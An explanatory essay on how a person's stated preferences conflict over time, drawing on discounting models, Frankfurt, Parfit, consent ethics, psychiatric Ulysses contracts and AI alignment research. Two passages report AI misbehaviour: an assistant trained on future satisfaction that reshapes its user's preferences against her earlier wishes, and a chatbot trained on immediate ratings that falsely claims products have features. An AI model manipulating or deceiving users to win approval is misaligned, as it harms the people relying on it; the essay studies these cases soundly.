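# When a Person's Stated Preferences Conflict Across Time or Between First- and Second-Order Desires

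## How one person's statements come to conflict

A person's stated preferences conflict when no course of action can satisfy all of them. She may ask for one thing and later for its opposite, ask a friend to hold her to a promise and then ask to be let off, or want something she wishes she did not want. The problem is old; Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, a survey of the economics of decisions that play out over time, note that writing about self-control is almost as old as writing itself, and cite Plato's picture of the soul as a charioteer with one noble horse and one unruly one. People who build AI assistants now face the same problem, because an assistant has to act on what its user tells it.

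*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman named Alice who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard all that and help her order fast food. Both instructions are clear and both come from Alice, but the assistant can't follow one without breaking the other. Doing nothing would break the later instruction, because here it amounts to refusing.

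### Four conflicts that look alike

A reader can't tell from Alice's second message why she sent it, and the reason matters. People reverse themselves for at least four reasons, and the reversals look the same to an observer.

Sometimes a person's statements conflict because the person learned something between making them. A man tells his calendar app to book him a run every morning, then twists his ankle on Tuesday and cancels the rest of the week. What he cares about has not changed. If someone had asked him on Monday what to do in case of a twisted ankle, he would have said to cancel. Ericson and Laibson, who also use the ankle example, define consistency in a way that allows for this. They compare what a person wants in advance for a certain date with what she wants when the date arrives, separately for each set of circumstances that might hold on that date. Someone whose answers match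 in every set of circumstances is consistent, however often her plans change.

Tastes can also change permanently. A fifteen-year-old tells a music service to play nothing but heavy metal, and at forty she asks for string quartets. She may have learned nothing new about heavy metal, and she would give her new answer whether asked about tonight or next year. But the line between learning and a change of taste is blurry. In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) calls human values changeable, meaning that experience and social pressure can shift the values themselves. A commenter on the post described someone who cared more about food than about his weight, grew fat, fell ill and then put his weight first. The commenter argued that a perfect reasoner would respond to the evidence in the same way, so the change was not a quirk of human nature. This disagreement may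 not matter much to someone taking instructions from the man, because his newer statement seems the better guide on either view, at least if nobody engineered the change.

In a predictable reversal, a person prefers one thing while the choice is distant, prefers the opposite when it is close, and changes back once the temptation has passed. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They write that virtually everyone would prefer the seven hours if asked on February 1, but that when April 1 came, most people would be apt to put the work off.

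Choices of snacks and films follow the same pattern as that thought experiment. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) reports a study by Read and van Leeuwen in which 74% of people chose fruit over chocolate as a snack for the following week, but 70% chose chocolate for the same day. If the same people made both choices, at least 44% must have switched. In another study it reports, people picked from 24 films, some light (*Four Weddings and a Funeral*) and some demanding (*Schindler's List*). For the same evening, 66% picked a light film, compared with 37% for the next Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

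If new information, such as unexpected hunger, explained the choice of chocolate, reversals should run in both directions, but they mostly run one way. *Intertemporal Choice Introduction*, a later lecture by Laibson (2022), lists some plans people rarely voice, such as eating more donuts next year or borrowing more on a credit card. Preferences that reverse as the moment of choice approaches, though the person has learned nothing new, are *time-inconsistent*.

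Finally, a person's statements can conflict at a single moment. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wishes that she did not want one, and she can say both sincerely. Waiting will not show that one statement was a mistake, and no fact about cigarettes would reconcile them, because the second is about her own desire.

### Asking for a refusal

Alice's first message was a *commitment request*, meaning that she asked the assistant to refuse a later request of her own. Other commitment requests ask for a delay, or for something that makes the later choice harder. People made such arrangements long before software existed. Ericson and Laibson describe a smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) quotes the economist Robert Strotz, who in the 1950s found the same motive in Christmas savings clubs and in the phrase "Give me a good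 kick if I don't do such and such".

A commitment request often combines a predictable reversal with a conflict between a desire and a desire about that desire. The smoker at the toilet expects to crave a cigarette by evening, and she does not want to act on that craving. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish *sophisticated* people, who know that their preferences will reverse, from *naive* people, who believe that tomorrow they will still want what they want today. Only sophisticated people have a reason to restrict their own later choices. A naive Alice would have told her assistant that she was going to eat well from now on, without seeing any need to mention refusals.

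Conflicts across time often involve a conflict between first- and second-order desires, but they don't have to. Someone who locks her savings until December may have no objection to her love of spending and may simply want the money to be there. A commitment request also doesn't prove that the person would otherwise have given in. Ericson and Laibson describe models in which having a temptation within reach is itself unpleasant. A person in such a model would exercise even if she could nap instead, but she would pay to remove the option of napping because resisting it takes effort. An assistant that sees only the request cannot tell whether the user fears she will give in or wants to avoid the effort of resisting.

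### How a plan reverses when no fact has changed

Economists describe preferences over time with a *discount function*, which gives the weight that a person puts on a cost or benefit according to how far off it is. In the standard version, *exponential discounting*, the weight shrinks by the same factor δ (delta, a number between 0 and 1) with each further day. If u₀ is how good or bad today is for her, u₁ tomorrow, and so on, then the value she puts on a plan today is

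U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a name that Laibson introduced in *Golden Eggs*, adds a second number β (beta), also between 0 and 1, which multiplies everything except the present:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β equals 1, this is the same as exponential discounting. When β is smaller, a person gives extra weight to whichever day is the present, compared with all later days.

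Laibson's 2022 lecture has an example simple enough to do in one's head. Exercise costs 6 units of well-being on the day and brings 8 units the day after. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so that the person marks everything in the future down by half and makes no further distinction between near and far. On the day before, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, and β halves both:

0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1

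The plan is worth having, and she sincerely intends to carry it out. On the day itself the cost has become present and counts in full, while the benefit is still in the future:

−6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2

She stays at home, although neither the effort nor the benefit differs from what she expected. If someone asks her that evening about exercising the next day, she again values it at +1. According to Ericson and Laibson, with a cost c and a later benefit b (and δ = 1), the plan reverses whenever b > c > βb. Here βb is 4, so any cost between 4 and 8 produces a reversal. If exercise cost 3, she would plan it and do it, and if it cost 9, she would do neither.

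An exponential discounter cannot reverse in this way. Take δ = 0.9 and β = 1. On the day before, exercise is worth 0.9 × (−6) + 0.81 × 8 = 1.08, and on the day it is worth −6 + 0.9 × 8 = 1.2. The earlier figure is always δ times the later one, so the two have the same sign. A very impatient exponential discounter, with δ = 0.7, would skip the exercise, but she would never have planned to do it. Exponential discounting also fits people's short-run impatience poorly. A person who discounted well-being by just 1% a day would, on Laibson's figures, value 100 units a year from now at about 2.6 units today. With β separate from δ, the model can describe someone who is impatient about this afternoon but still saves for retirement.

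Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, state that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces preference reversals, citing Strotz. Ericson and Laibson write that it is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. The two claims are compatible because Skalse and Abate consider only weights that depend on the delay between now and the event, while Ericson and Laibson also allow weights tied to particular dates. With date-specific weights, a person's earlier and later selves could agree that a certain period counts for less, and no reversal would follow.

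The arithmetic doesn't establish that +1 is the correct valuation and −2 a mistake. A β below 1 is usually called *present bias*, but Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused" for the wider family of such preferences because calling them a "bias" prejudges the behaviour as an error. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that comparing the welfare of someone with time-inconsistent preferences is problematic in principle, because a change that pleases her at one date may displease her at another. In most situations they find it natural to take the long-run view, which is what she would now wish about her future behaviour if she were fully informed, but they acknowledge that this is a choice of standpoint.

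### Wanting, and wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the vocabulary for the smoker's kind of conflict in 1971. A *first-order desire* is a desire for a thing or an action, such as a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, lack or act on some first-order desire, such as wanting not to want to smoke. Sider's teaching handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* includes two more of Frankfurt's terms. A person's *will* is the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a *second-order volition* is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug but also wants to refrain from taking it, and wants the desire to refrain to prevail. The craving prevails, and he takes the drug. In one sense he has done what he wanted, since the craving was his, but he can also say that he was moved by "a force other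 than his own", a phrase of Frankfurt's quoted in course notes from Pomona College. Frankfurt contrasts him with the *wanton*, who may have the same clash of cravings but has no preference about which of them prevails. Philosophers still disagree about whether a second-order desire deserves more authority than the desire it is about.

The addict's conflict, unlike the exerciser's, doesn't require a change of preference over time. He can crave the drug and hate the craving every day for years. The exerciser does change her preference when she decides to stay at home, but she may do so cheerfully, with no opinion about her own laziness. Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people want, use the broader word *meta-preference* for any preference about one's own preferences. It covers the addict's wish not to crave the drug, and also a rule such as "when I am torn, go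 by what I said in the morning".

### What a learner has to settle

Here, a *learner* is a system that infers what a person wants from her statements or behaviour and acts on the result. One well-studied method is inverse reinforcement learning. The learner's designers assume a model of how preferences produce behaviour, for instance that people usually pick the options they value more. The learner uses this model to infer a *reward function* from what a person did. A reward function is a rule that gives each action and outcome a number for how good it is to her.

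Inferring a person's preferences from her choices is hard when she reverses herself. Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and +30 for the benefit afterwards. She weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), a form of hyperbolic discounting. At the front desk, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, so she buys the membership. Once she is inside, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so she goes home. It is unclear whether a system designed to help her should encourage her to exercise or help her leave. Skalse and Abate conclude that, with preferences like these, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one way of acting is better than another.

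According to Carroll and colleagues, existing alignment techniques model human preferences with a single, static reward function. Such a function assigns one value to fast food on a Friday night, but Alice's statements imply two. A learner that uses such a function therefore needs a *governing statement*, the one it treats as authoritative when a person's statements conflict. Designers choose one even if they never think about it, for example by having an assistant obey the most recent message or treat Alice's first instruction as permanent.

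It would help to know which kind of conflict Alice is in, but her message fits several. Her doctor may have told her that the test results belonged to another patient, or she may care less about her health than she once did. She may be hungry at ten at night, just as she foresaw, or she may want the burger and wish she didn't. The assistant could ask her, and often should, but she would be answering at ten at night while hungry, so her answer may not settle the question.

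Carroll and colleagues, who use the story to motivate a general formal model of changing preferences, then extend it. Suppose developers trained Alice's assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it scored better by soothing her worries about her health than by continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant then ignores her initial wishes and supports her in eating badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what it did, but the Alice who wrote the first message might find this outcome horrifying and call it manipulation. A friend choosing between two things Alice said must usually accept whatever she later thinks of the choice, whereas this assistant has helped to shape her later opinion. The case leaves open which of her statements should govern and who should decide.

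## The case for the latest statement

The simplest response to Alice's two messages is to obey the second and order her fast food. People treat one another this way in most of daily life. If a customer orders salad and then asks for soup instead, the waiter brings soup without weighing the two orders. AI developers' written guidelines for their assistants generally start from the same presumption.

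A person usually knows more when she makes her latest statement. She remembers what she said before and why, and she knows what has happened since. She also has to live with the result. Suppose a man plans on Monday to go running later in the week, then twists his ankle. If a calendar app held him to that plan, he would have to run on an injury he didn't have when he made it.

An assistant that obeys the latest message also doesn't have to work out why Alice changed her mind. If her doctor has corrected a mistake, or if her priorities have changed for good, the new message is the better guide to her wishes. Temptation is the only reason to hesitate, and an assistant that wrongly suspects it overrules an adult who knows what she wants. Mistakes made by obeying are also usually easy to correct, because a person who regrets her latest instruction can give another. But a new instruction doesn't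 help her if the assistant treats an old one as permanent.

### Consent that a person can take back

A person's right to change their mind is strongest when other people need their consent. In *Fickle Consent*, Dougherty argues that present dissent trumps past consent. In one example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and asks a friend to pierce his ear, but on the morning of the appointment he loses his nerve and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong for the friend to pierce his ear.

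It is surprisingly hard to explain why. Unlike consent, a promise to help someone move house still binds Alfred after he says he takes it back. Appealing to Alfred's autonomy doesn't settle which decision should count, because last week's decision was also his own. Dougherty considers treating past and present Alfred as separate people who can't consent for each other, but rejects the idea because past Alfred then couldn't bind present Alfred with a promise. He argues instead that a rule letting people withdraw consent serves their interests better than a rule holding them to it. This argument leaves room for exceptions where a different rule would serve people better, and commitment requests might be one.

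Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, discusses a harder case from a video that spread widely in 2013. A woman stands at the edge of a cliff, attached to a rope, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend not to push her, but he does. She later revealed that she had asked him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because acting on someone's body without consent is a serious wrong, while holding back after the person has consented is not comparably wrong. The standard for giving consent should therefore be high and the standard for withdrawing it low, and fear is a legitimate reason to withdraw.

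Dougherty makes an exception for dissent that is not "well-formed". This condition matters in dementia, where a patient's present wishes may contradict a directive she wrote years before. He thinks a surgeon may plausibly carry on when a patient who agreed to an operation without anaesthetic begs him to stop, but Sun regards this as a violation. People also disagree about calm dissent. Dougherty discusses a version of the Sirens story by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the song leaves sailors sane and only changes what they want. Odysseus, tied to the mast at his own request, calmly asks his crew to release him. Dougherty thinks the crew must do so, but when he put the case to a philosophy conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 that they could keep him tied.

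Much of this may not apply to Alice. Sun limits her claim to consent about one's own body and allows that consent about property can be irrevocable, as when someone gives a present. An assistant that declines to order a burger does not touch Alice or stop her from phoning the restaurant. Under the argument from consent, she would have a strong complaint if the assistant locked the kitchen, but a much weaker one if it only declined to help.

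### Whether past desires deserve any weight

A more radical defence of the latest statement is that a desire the person no longer has gives nobody a reason to act. Parfit (1984) examined this idea in *Reasons and Persons* while attacking the Self-interest Theory, according to which a rational person does whatever is best for her over her whole life. In the version relevant here, what is best for her is whatever best fulfils all her desires, past, present and future.

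Some desires depend on their own persistence, as when someone wants to swim when the moon rises only if she still feels like it by then. But many desires carry no such condition. Parfit imagines that he spends fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a fund to preserve it, wanting above all that the city survive and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If every desire in a life counts equally, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, those fifty years could outweigh anything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he does not want to pay and never will again.

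A defender of the theory could answer that people may ignore desires they lost by changing their minds about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible but incomplete, because people also lose desires in other ways. Between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted to be a poet more than anything, and he wanted this even if he later wanted something else. He lost the wish without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. If past desires count, he has a strong reason to write poems now, though he no longer has any desire to. Parfit expects most people to find that hard to believe.

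Like the young Parfit's wish, Alice's first message was meant to hold whatever she wanted later. If Parfit is right, a desire worded that way still stops counting once the person no longer has it. But Alice probably still wants to be healthy. At ten at night she may want a burger more than she wants to look after herself, and still want both. The poet case supports ignoring wishes that a person has lost, and a single message ordering fast food is poor evidence that Alice has lost hers.

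### From the latest word to the last

If Alice's statement tonight should override last month's because she knows more now, then her statement tomorrow should override both, because she will know how the burger tasted and how she felt afterwards. A *hindsight judgement* is a person's evaluation of an action after living with its consequences. Anyone who favours later statements because they are better informed seems bound to favour hindsight judgements over anything said beforehand. But a learner that adopts this standard must act before the judgement exists, so it can only predict it.

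Parfit's argument is harder to extend. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to values he now thinks worthless. If he believed he was growing wiser, he would have reason to defer to his later views, but then he would in effect have adopted them already. People also don't always grow wiser. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. On this argument, a person's present view has authority because she holds it when she acts, and a forecast of her future view lacks that authority.

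Alfred's case supports the same conclusion. His friend correctly predicts that Alfred will approve, but is still not permitted to pick up the needle. So the two main arguments for following the latest statement conflict when a later judgement is expected. The argument from better information favours the judgement the person will make in hindsight, while the argument from the right to change one's mind favours what the person says now.

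Some philosophers treat later approval as a kind of consent. Chwang, who defends this idea, quotes Gerald Dworkin's description of parental authority as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. According to Sun, Chwang takes consent to be an attitude of not minding, of being unwilling to press charges or demand compensation, and thinks it doesn't matter whether the attitude comes before or after the act. Sun doubts that a later attitude can make an act consensual if it was non-consensual at the time.

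### The "thank you" theory

Alan Stone gave the name "thank you" theory to an argument used in psychiatry, that doctors may admit some patients against their will because the patients will be grateful after treatment. In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) tested that prediction at two hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia. They interviewed 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission and about 270 of them again some weeks after discharge.

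Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it, though 61% of the involuntary patients in this group still denied it. Only 9 of 198 changed their minds the other way. Yet the patients reported as much coercion as they had at the start, and their feelings about the admission had not improved. Many had come to agree with the doctors, but they showed little sign of gratitude. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports a similar split in South Africa, where two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed admission but only somewhat more than a third were pleased about it.

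Rates of later approval vary widely. *Coercion in psychiatric care* summarises a review by Katsakou and colleagues, which found that between 33% and 81% of patients came to regard their involuntary admission as justified or the treatment as beneficial. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, reports a rate of 62.6% among 1,353 patients after three months. The rate was lower among forcibly medicated patients (57.7%) than among the rest (64.6%). A third of the original patients were not interviewed at three months.

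In London, Owen and colleagues (2009) found in *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* that approval was more likely among patients who had regained the capacity to make decisions about their treatment. This supports the theory more than a high approval rate alone would, because recovered capacity is a reason to trust patients' later judgment regardless of what they conclude.

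Gardner and colleagues interpret their results using the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's argument that later approval does not cancel the earlier refusal, though it may show that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. *Weak Paternalism* makes a similar point about later disapproval. Suppose someone stops a man with impaired judgement from crossing an unsafe bridge, and the man later condemns the interference. His complaint makes it wrong to stop him again, but it does not make the original interference wrong if nobody knew he would object. On both accounts, a hindsight judgement is useful evidence about how to treat people in future, but it does not settle whether the earlier act was permissible.

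### Training a language model on hindsight

Researchers have applied a similar idea to training chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), evaluators compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that someone who rates advice as soon as she gets it is partly rating her own forecast of how it will turn out. A model can therefore get a better rating by making her forecast too optimistic. The paper proposes *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

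The main test used a simulated shop. A customer needs a certain feature, such as an 8K television screen, and must choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the customer can't. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1. A larger language model played the customer and chose the better of two conversations, either right after the decision or after learning the outcome. The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing there by exaggerating.

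Training one small model (Llama-2-7B) on immediate feedback raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase scored −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but purchases scored 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K screens when none did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

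Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online, gave each a requirement and assigned each to a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
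|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the moment of decision people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their immediate ratings gave no warning that one was misleading them.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect hindsight to work. Suppose that each step into the future counts γ (gamma, a number below 1) times as much as the step before it. Then comparing two ways of acting by their results over N steps, instead of over the whole future, introduces an error of at most

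γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. The longer the evaluator waits, the closer she comes to a complete judgement.

The proof and the experiments both assume that what the person wants stays fixed. Participants received a requirement at the start, and nothing that happened could make them stop needing 8K. In hindsight, they learned a fact about a television. The study is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know the facts, as with the man and his ankle. It has no bearing on whether Alice's later preferences should outrank her earlier ones, because nobody's preferences changed during the study. The experimenters could also score a purchase only because they had decided in advance what each customer wanted.

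### Statements from the moment of temptation

The obvious objection to obeying a person's latest statement is that she may make it when she is least fit to choose. Alice may turn down a burger a day ahead and want it once it is close, just as the exerciser planned her workout and then stayed at home. Someone who wanted Alice to accept the burger could wait until dinner time to ask her, and under this rule her yes would override her earlier refusal.

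A defender can reply by proposing a cooling-off period. Consumer law in many countries lets buyers cancel certain purchases within a few days, and an assistant could take food orders only a day ahead. Alice would then decline the burger, and the assistant would have followed her latest instruction without overruling her. But a defender who proposes this concedes that a statement's authority does not come from its being the latest. The designer has chosen how far ahead Alice must order, and a day's delay amounts to a refusal for someone who wants dinner tonight.

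The other reply is to appeal to hindsight, since by breakfast Alice will probably side with her first message. That concedes even more, because the assistant would be going against what she says now based on a prediction, as Alfred's friend would be if he pierced the ear. Hindsight is also biased, because, as Parfit observes, people care less about pleasures and pains once they are over. At breakfast Alice has indigestion and the pleasure of the burger is over, so she may regret even a burger that was worth having.

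### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People also stop wanting what they can't have, and philosophers call the resulting preferences *adaptive preferences*. Elster asked why anyone should measure justice by how far people's wants are satisfied if those wants have shrunk to fit what was available. The same question applies to judgements made in hindsight. Alice could end up satisfied with either assistant. After a year of refusals she may say that she never much liked burgers, and after a year of deliveries she may say that she never much minded her weight.

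A patient's approval can depend on other people's. One patient in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* accepted that forced admission had been necessary, adding, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" Doctors also have a stake in such answers. *The Challenge to Psychiatry as Society’s Agent for Mental Illness Treatment*, an editorial on the study by Gardner and colleagues, remarks that hardly anything reassures a psychiatrist who has forced an admission as much as a grateful patient. Still, the study is evidence against explaining later approval entirely as adaptation. If patients had simply come to terms with what happened, or had become happier in general, they should also have remembered less coercion, and they did not.

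A natural reply is to discount any judgement that the system itself produced. This is a reasonable precaution because, as Carroll and colleagues show formally, rewarding a system for a person's final approval can reward it for changing that person. Elster proposed telling adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference reverses when circumstances do. A fox who calls grapes sour only while they are out of reach has adapted to not having them, rather than learned something about them. But an assistant can't easily run such a test on Alice's whole way of living. And a doctor who explains a diagnosis well also produces the judgement that her patient later reaches, which few people would want to discount. Anyone who makes this reply needs to explain which influences are acceptable, and can't work that out from the order of Alice's statements.

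### Choices that change the judge

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a problem that would remain even if nobody had influenced anyone. Some experiences teach a person what she could not have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about. Paul's opening example is an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but they are judging as vampires, and the person deciding can't know what their life is like until she has joined them. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Many parents could not wish their child away, and many people who never had children are content not to have had them, so a person may approve in hindsight of whichever option she took.

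A person can also judge both options wrong in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's poet into a case they call the writer's curse. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could motivate him to start. He would be averse to the life if he became a poet, but he will keep wishing for it if the assistant does nothing. An assistant that relied on his final judgment would therefore find that it had chosen wrongly in either case.

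Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be. A defender of hindsight could therefore count a later judgement only if the person agreed beforehand to accept it, as when someone takes up the violin expecting her ear to change. This would exclude Alice's contentment, because the assistant soothed her into it without asking. It would also mean that a person's later judgement has authority only because she agreed to it in advance.

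## The case for an earlier commitment

If a person can agree in advance to accept a later judgement, she can also agree in advance to have a later request refused. Odysseus did this when he told his crew to tie him tighter if he begged for release. In Homer's version, unlike Egan's, the song bewitches anyone who hears it, so few people think the crew should have untied him. It is less clear what this implies for Alice, who is hungry at ten at night but otherwise herself.

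### Binding oneself and planning around oneself

Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* with Odysseus's orders and asked what a rational person does once he sees that he won't keep to his own plans. One possibility is to *precommit* by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought the strongest such device open to most people was perhaps joining the army, or else marriage. He expected people to regret such steps, at least for a while, because otherwise they would have had no reason to take them. On this view, Alice's request for fast food doesn't show that her first message was a mistake, because she sent that message expecting the request.

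The other possibility, which Strotz called *consistent planning*, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually carry out. In the gym example from Skalse and Abate, the person buys a membership because she values the whole plan at +1, then goes home without exercising. A consistent planner foresees that she would pay 1 unit for a membership and get nothing for it, so she doesn't buy one.

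Now suppose she will forfeit 2 units to a friend if she leaves without exercising. Inside the gym, leaving is worth −2 instead of 0, while exercising is still worth −1, so she exercises. At the front desk, the plan is worth +1 again, and she never has to forfeit anything. With precommitment, she gets the exercise she would give up under consistent planning, provided the friend really would collect.

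Strotz believed that people would always prefer to precommit if the future were certain. He thought precommitment was rare because people are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which also makes them willing to pay to keep their options open. For example, agreeing to a penalty for missing a workout is a bad idea for someone who may twist her ankle on the way to the gym.

The economist Thomas Schelling was interested in the outsiders who hold people to such arrangements. In *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), he described a Denver clinic that invited patients addicted to cocaine to write a letter confessing their addiction. A doctor, for example, might address his to his licensing board. The clinic then tested the patients at random times and sent the letter if a test found cocaine. Schelling also pointed out that the law gives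 little help, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so a promise to oneself isn't binding.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster defined binding oneself as carrying out one decision to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. He required the first decision to start some process in the outside world, so a mere resolution doesn't count. Alice has bound herself in this sense only if her assistant will actually refuse her. Elster thought Ulysses was not fully rational, since a fully rational man would not have needed ropes. But Ulysses was not helpless either, because he knew his weakness and guarded against it.

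### What distance does for a judgement

None of this shows that the person who makes the commitment ought to prevail over the one who wants to break it. Strotz described an individual over time as an infinity of individuals. He compared them to brothers, the eldest of whom controls the family estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Economists normally defer to what the consumer wants, but here they would first have to decide which brother is the consumer. Strotz asked at which date a man was sovereign if he set up an irrevocable trust and later tried to revoke it.

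His tentative answer is that Mr Smith in 1955 can weigh the interests of the Mr Smith of 1960 against those of the Mr Smith of 1970 as well as anybody can, because neither date is near enough to tempt him. The quasi-hyperbolic formula gives the same result. Since β multiplies everything after today, it cancels out of any comparison between two later days. The day before exercising, the plan is worth β × (−6 + 8), which is positive whatever β is. On the day itself it is worth −6 + 8β, which is positive only if β is above 0.75. People who face the same costs and benefits but differ in how much extra weight they give the present will therefore agree the day before that exercising is worthwhile, but may disagree on the day.

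Setting aside risk and uncertainty, Strotz would therefore let Mr Smith commit himself, as long as the commitment did not begin for a couple of years. He distrusted commitments that bring quick satisfaction and later burdens. Used-car sellers in his day offered terms with no down payment and nothing due for two months. A buyer who signed bound his later self, just as someone who joins a savings plan does. So a statement should not prevail merely because it came first. If Alice had told her assistant one hungry evening to order burgers every Friday for a year and ignore any cancellation, the earlier message would have been the one she sent under temptation.

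Deciding in advance keeps temptation out of the judgement, but it also means deciding without things a person can only know at the time, such as how tired she is. Strotz himself thought that the ethical issues remained "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients can sign a *self-binding directive*, often called a Ulysses contract, in which they consent in advance to admission and treatment that they expect to refuse when the time comes. The clearest use is for bipolar disorder. During a manic episode a person may spend large sums of money, but doctors can usually compel treatment only when there is a risk of significant harm to health. Matthé Scholten, a researcher quoted by Ruhr University Bochum (2023), says that the social and financial damage often comes before that point, and that patients regret it afterwards.

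The Netherlands has had legal provisions for such directives since 2008. According to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023), a patient must be at least 16 and have *mental capacity*, the ability to make treatment decisions based on her own values. She writes the directive while she is well, with the professional who treats her, and an independent physician assesses her capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances that call for compulsory treatment, give instructions for the treatment, set a maximum duration and state when treatment must stop. Fivoor's *Factsheet zelfverbindingsverklaring* (2020), written for a Dutch care provider, adds that the patient, the clinician responsible for her care and the medical director all sign it, and that the public prosecutor receives a copy.

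The patient chooses the trigger, usually the signs that marked the start of her earlier episodes. Gergel and Owen (2015) describe a man, P, who lists his early warning signs and asks to be assessed for compulsory detention if they appear. He knows the signs from having been ill before. Someone else has to notice them, so a partner, relative or friend is usually involved.

*Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* explains that, without a directive, a Dutch judge can order compulsory care only after finding a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm and no milder way to prevent it. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people with experience of Dutch directives, and one patient said that care under these criteria would come too late: "I just don't reach that level, so they wouldn't be able to admit me." But acting on a directive also requires legal authorisation,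 and the delay can defeat much of the purpose of acting early. Scholten and colleagues report that authorisation can take more than four weeks.

Scholten and colleagues think it is impermissible to override a treatment refusal by a patient who still has capacity. But the directive is meant to take effect at the first signs of an episode, when the patient may not yet have lost capacity. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this as the main concern about using directives for early intervention. Gergel and Owen have proposed that patients describe their own signs of lost capacity in the directive, so that the assessor knows what to look for.

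A Dutch patient can change or revoke her directive only while she has capacity, according to the health lawyer Slabbers in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*. Fivoor adds that she must follow the same procedure as when she wrote it. Washington State gives patients more choice. The Revised Code of Washington's *Execution of directive* (2018) requires every directive to state whether the writer wants to be able to revoke it during incapacity. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5370* explains that people differ about whether they want this power. If a directive reaches its expiry date while the writer is incapacitated, it normally stays in force until she regains capacity, according to Thomson Reuters' *Washington mental health advance directive* (2015).

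Other countries allow less. In Germany, a patient's advance refusal of treatment binds her doctors, but she can't lower the threshold for treating her against her wishes at the time. In England and Wales, a patient can ask in advance to be assessed when certain symptoms appear, and the assessors may take her request into account.

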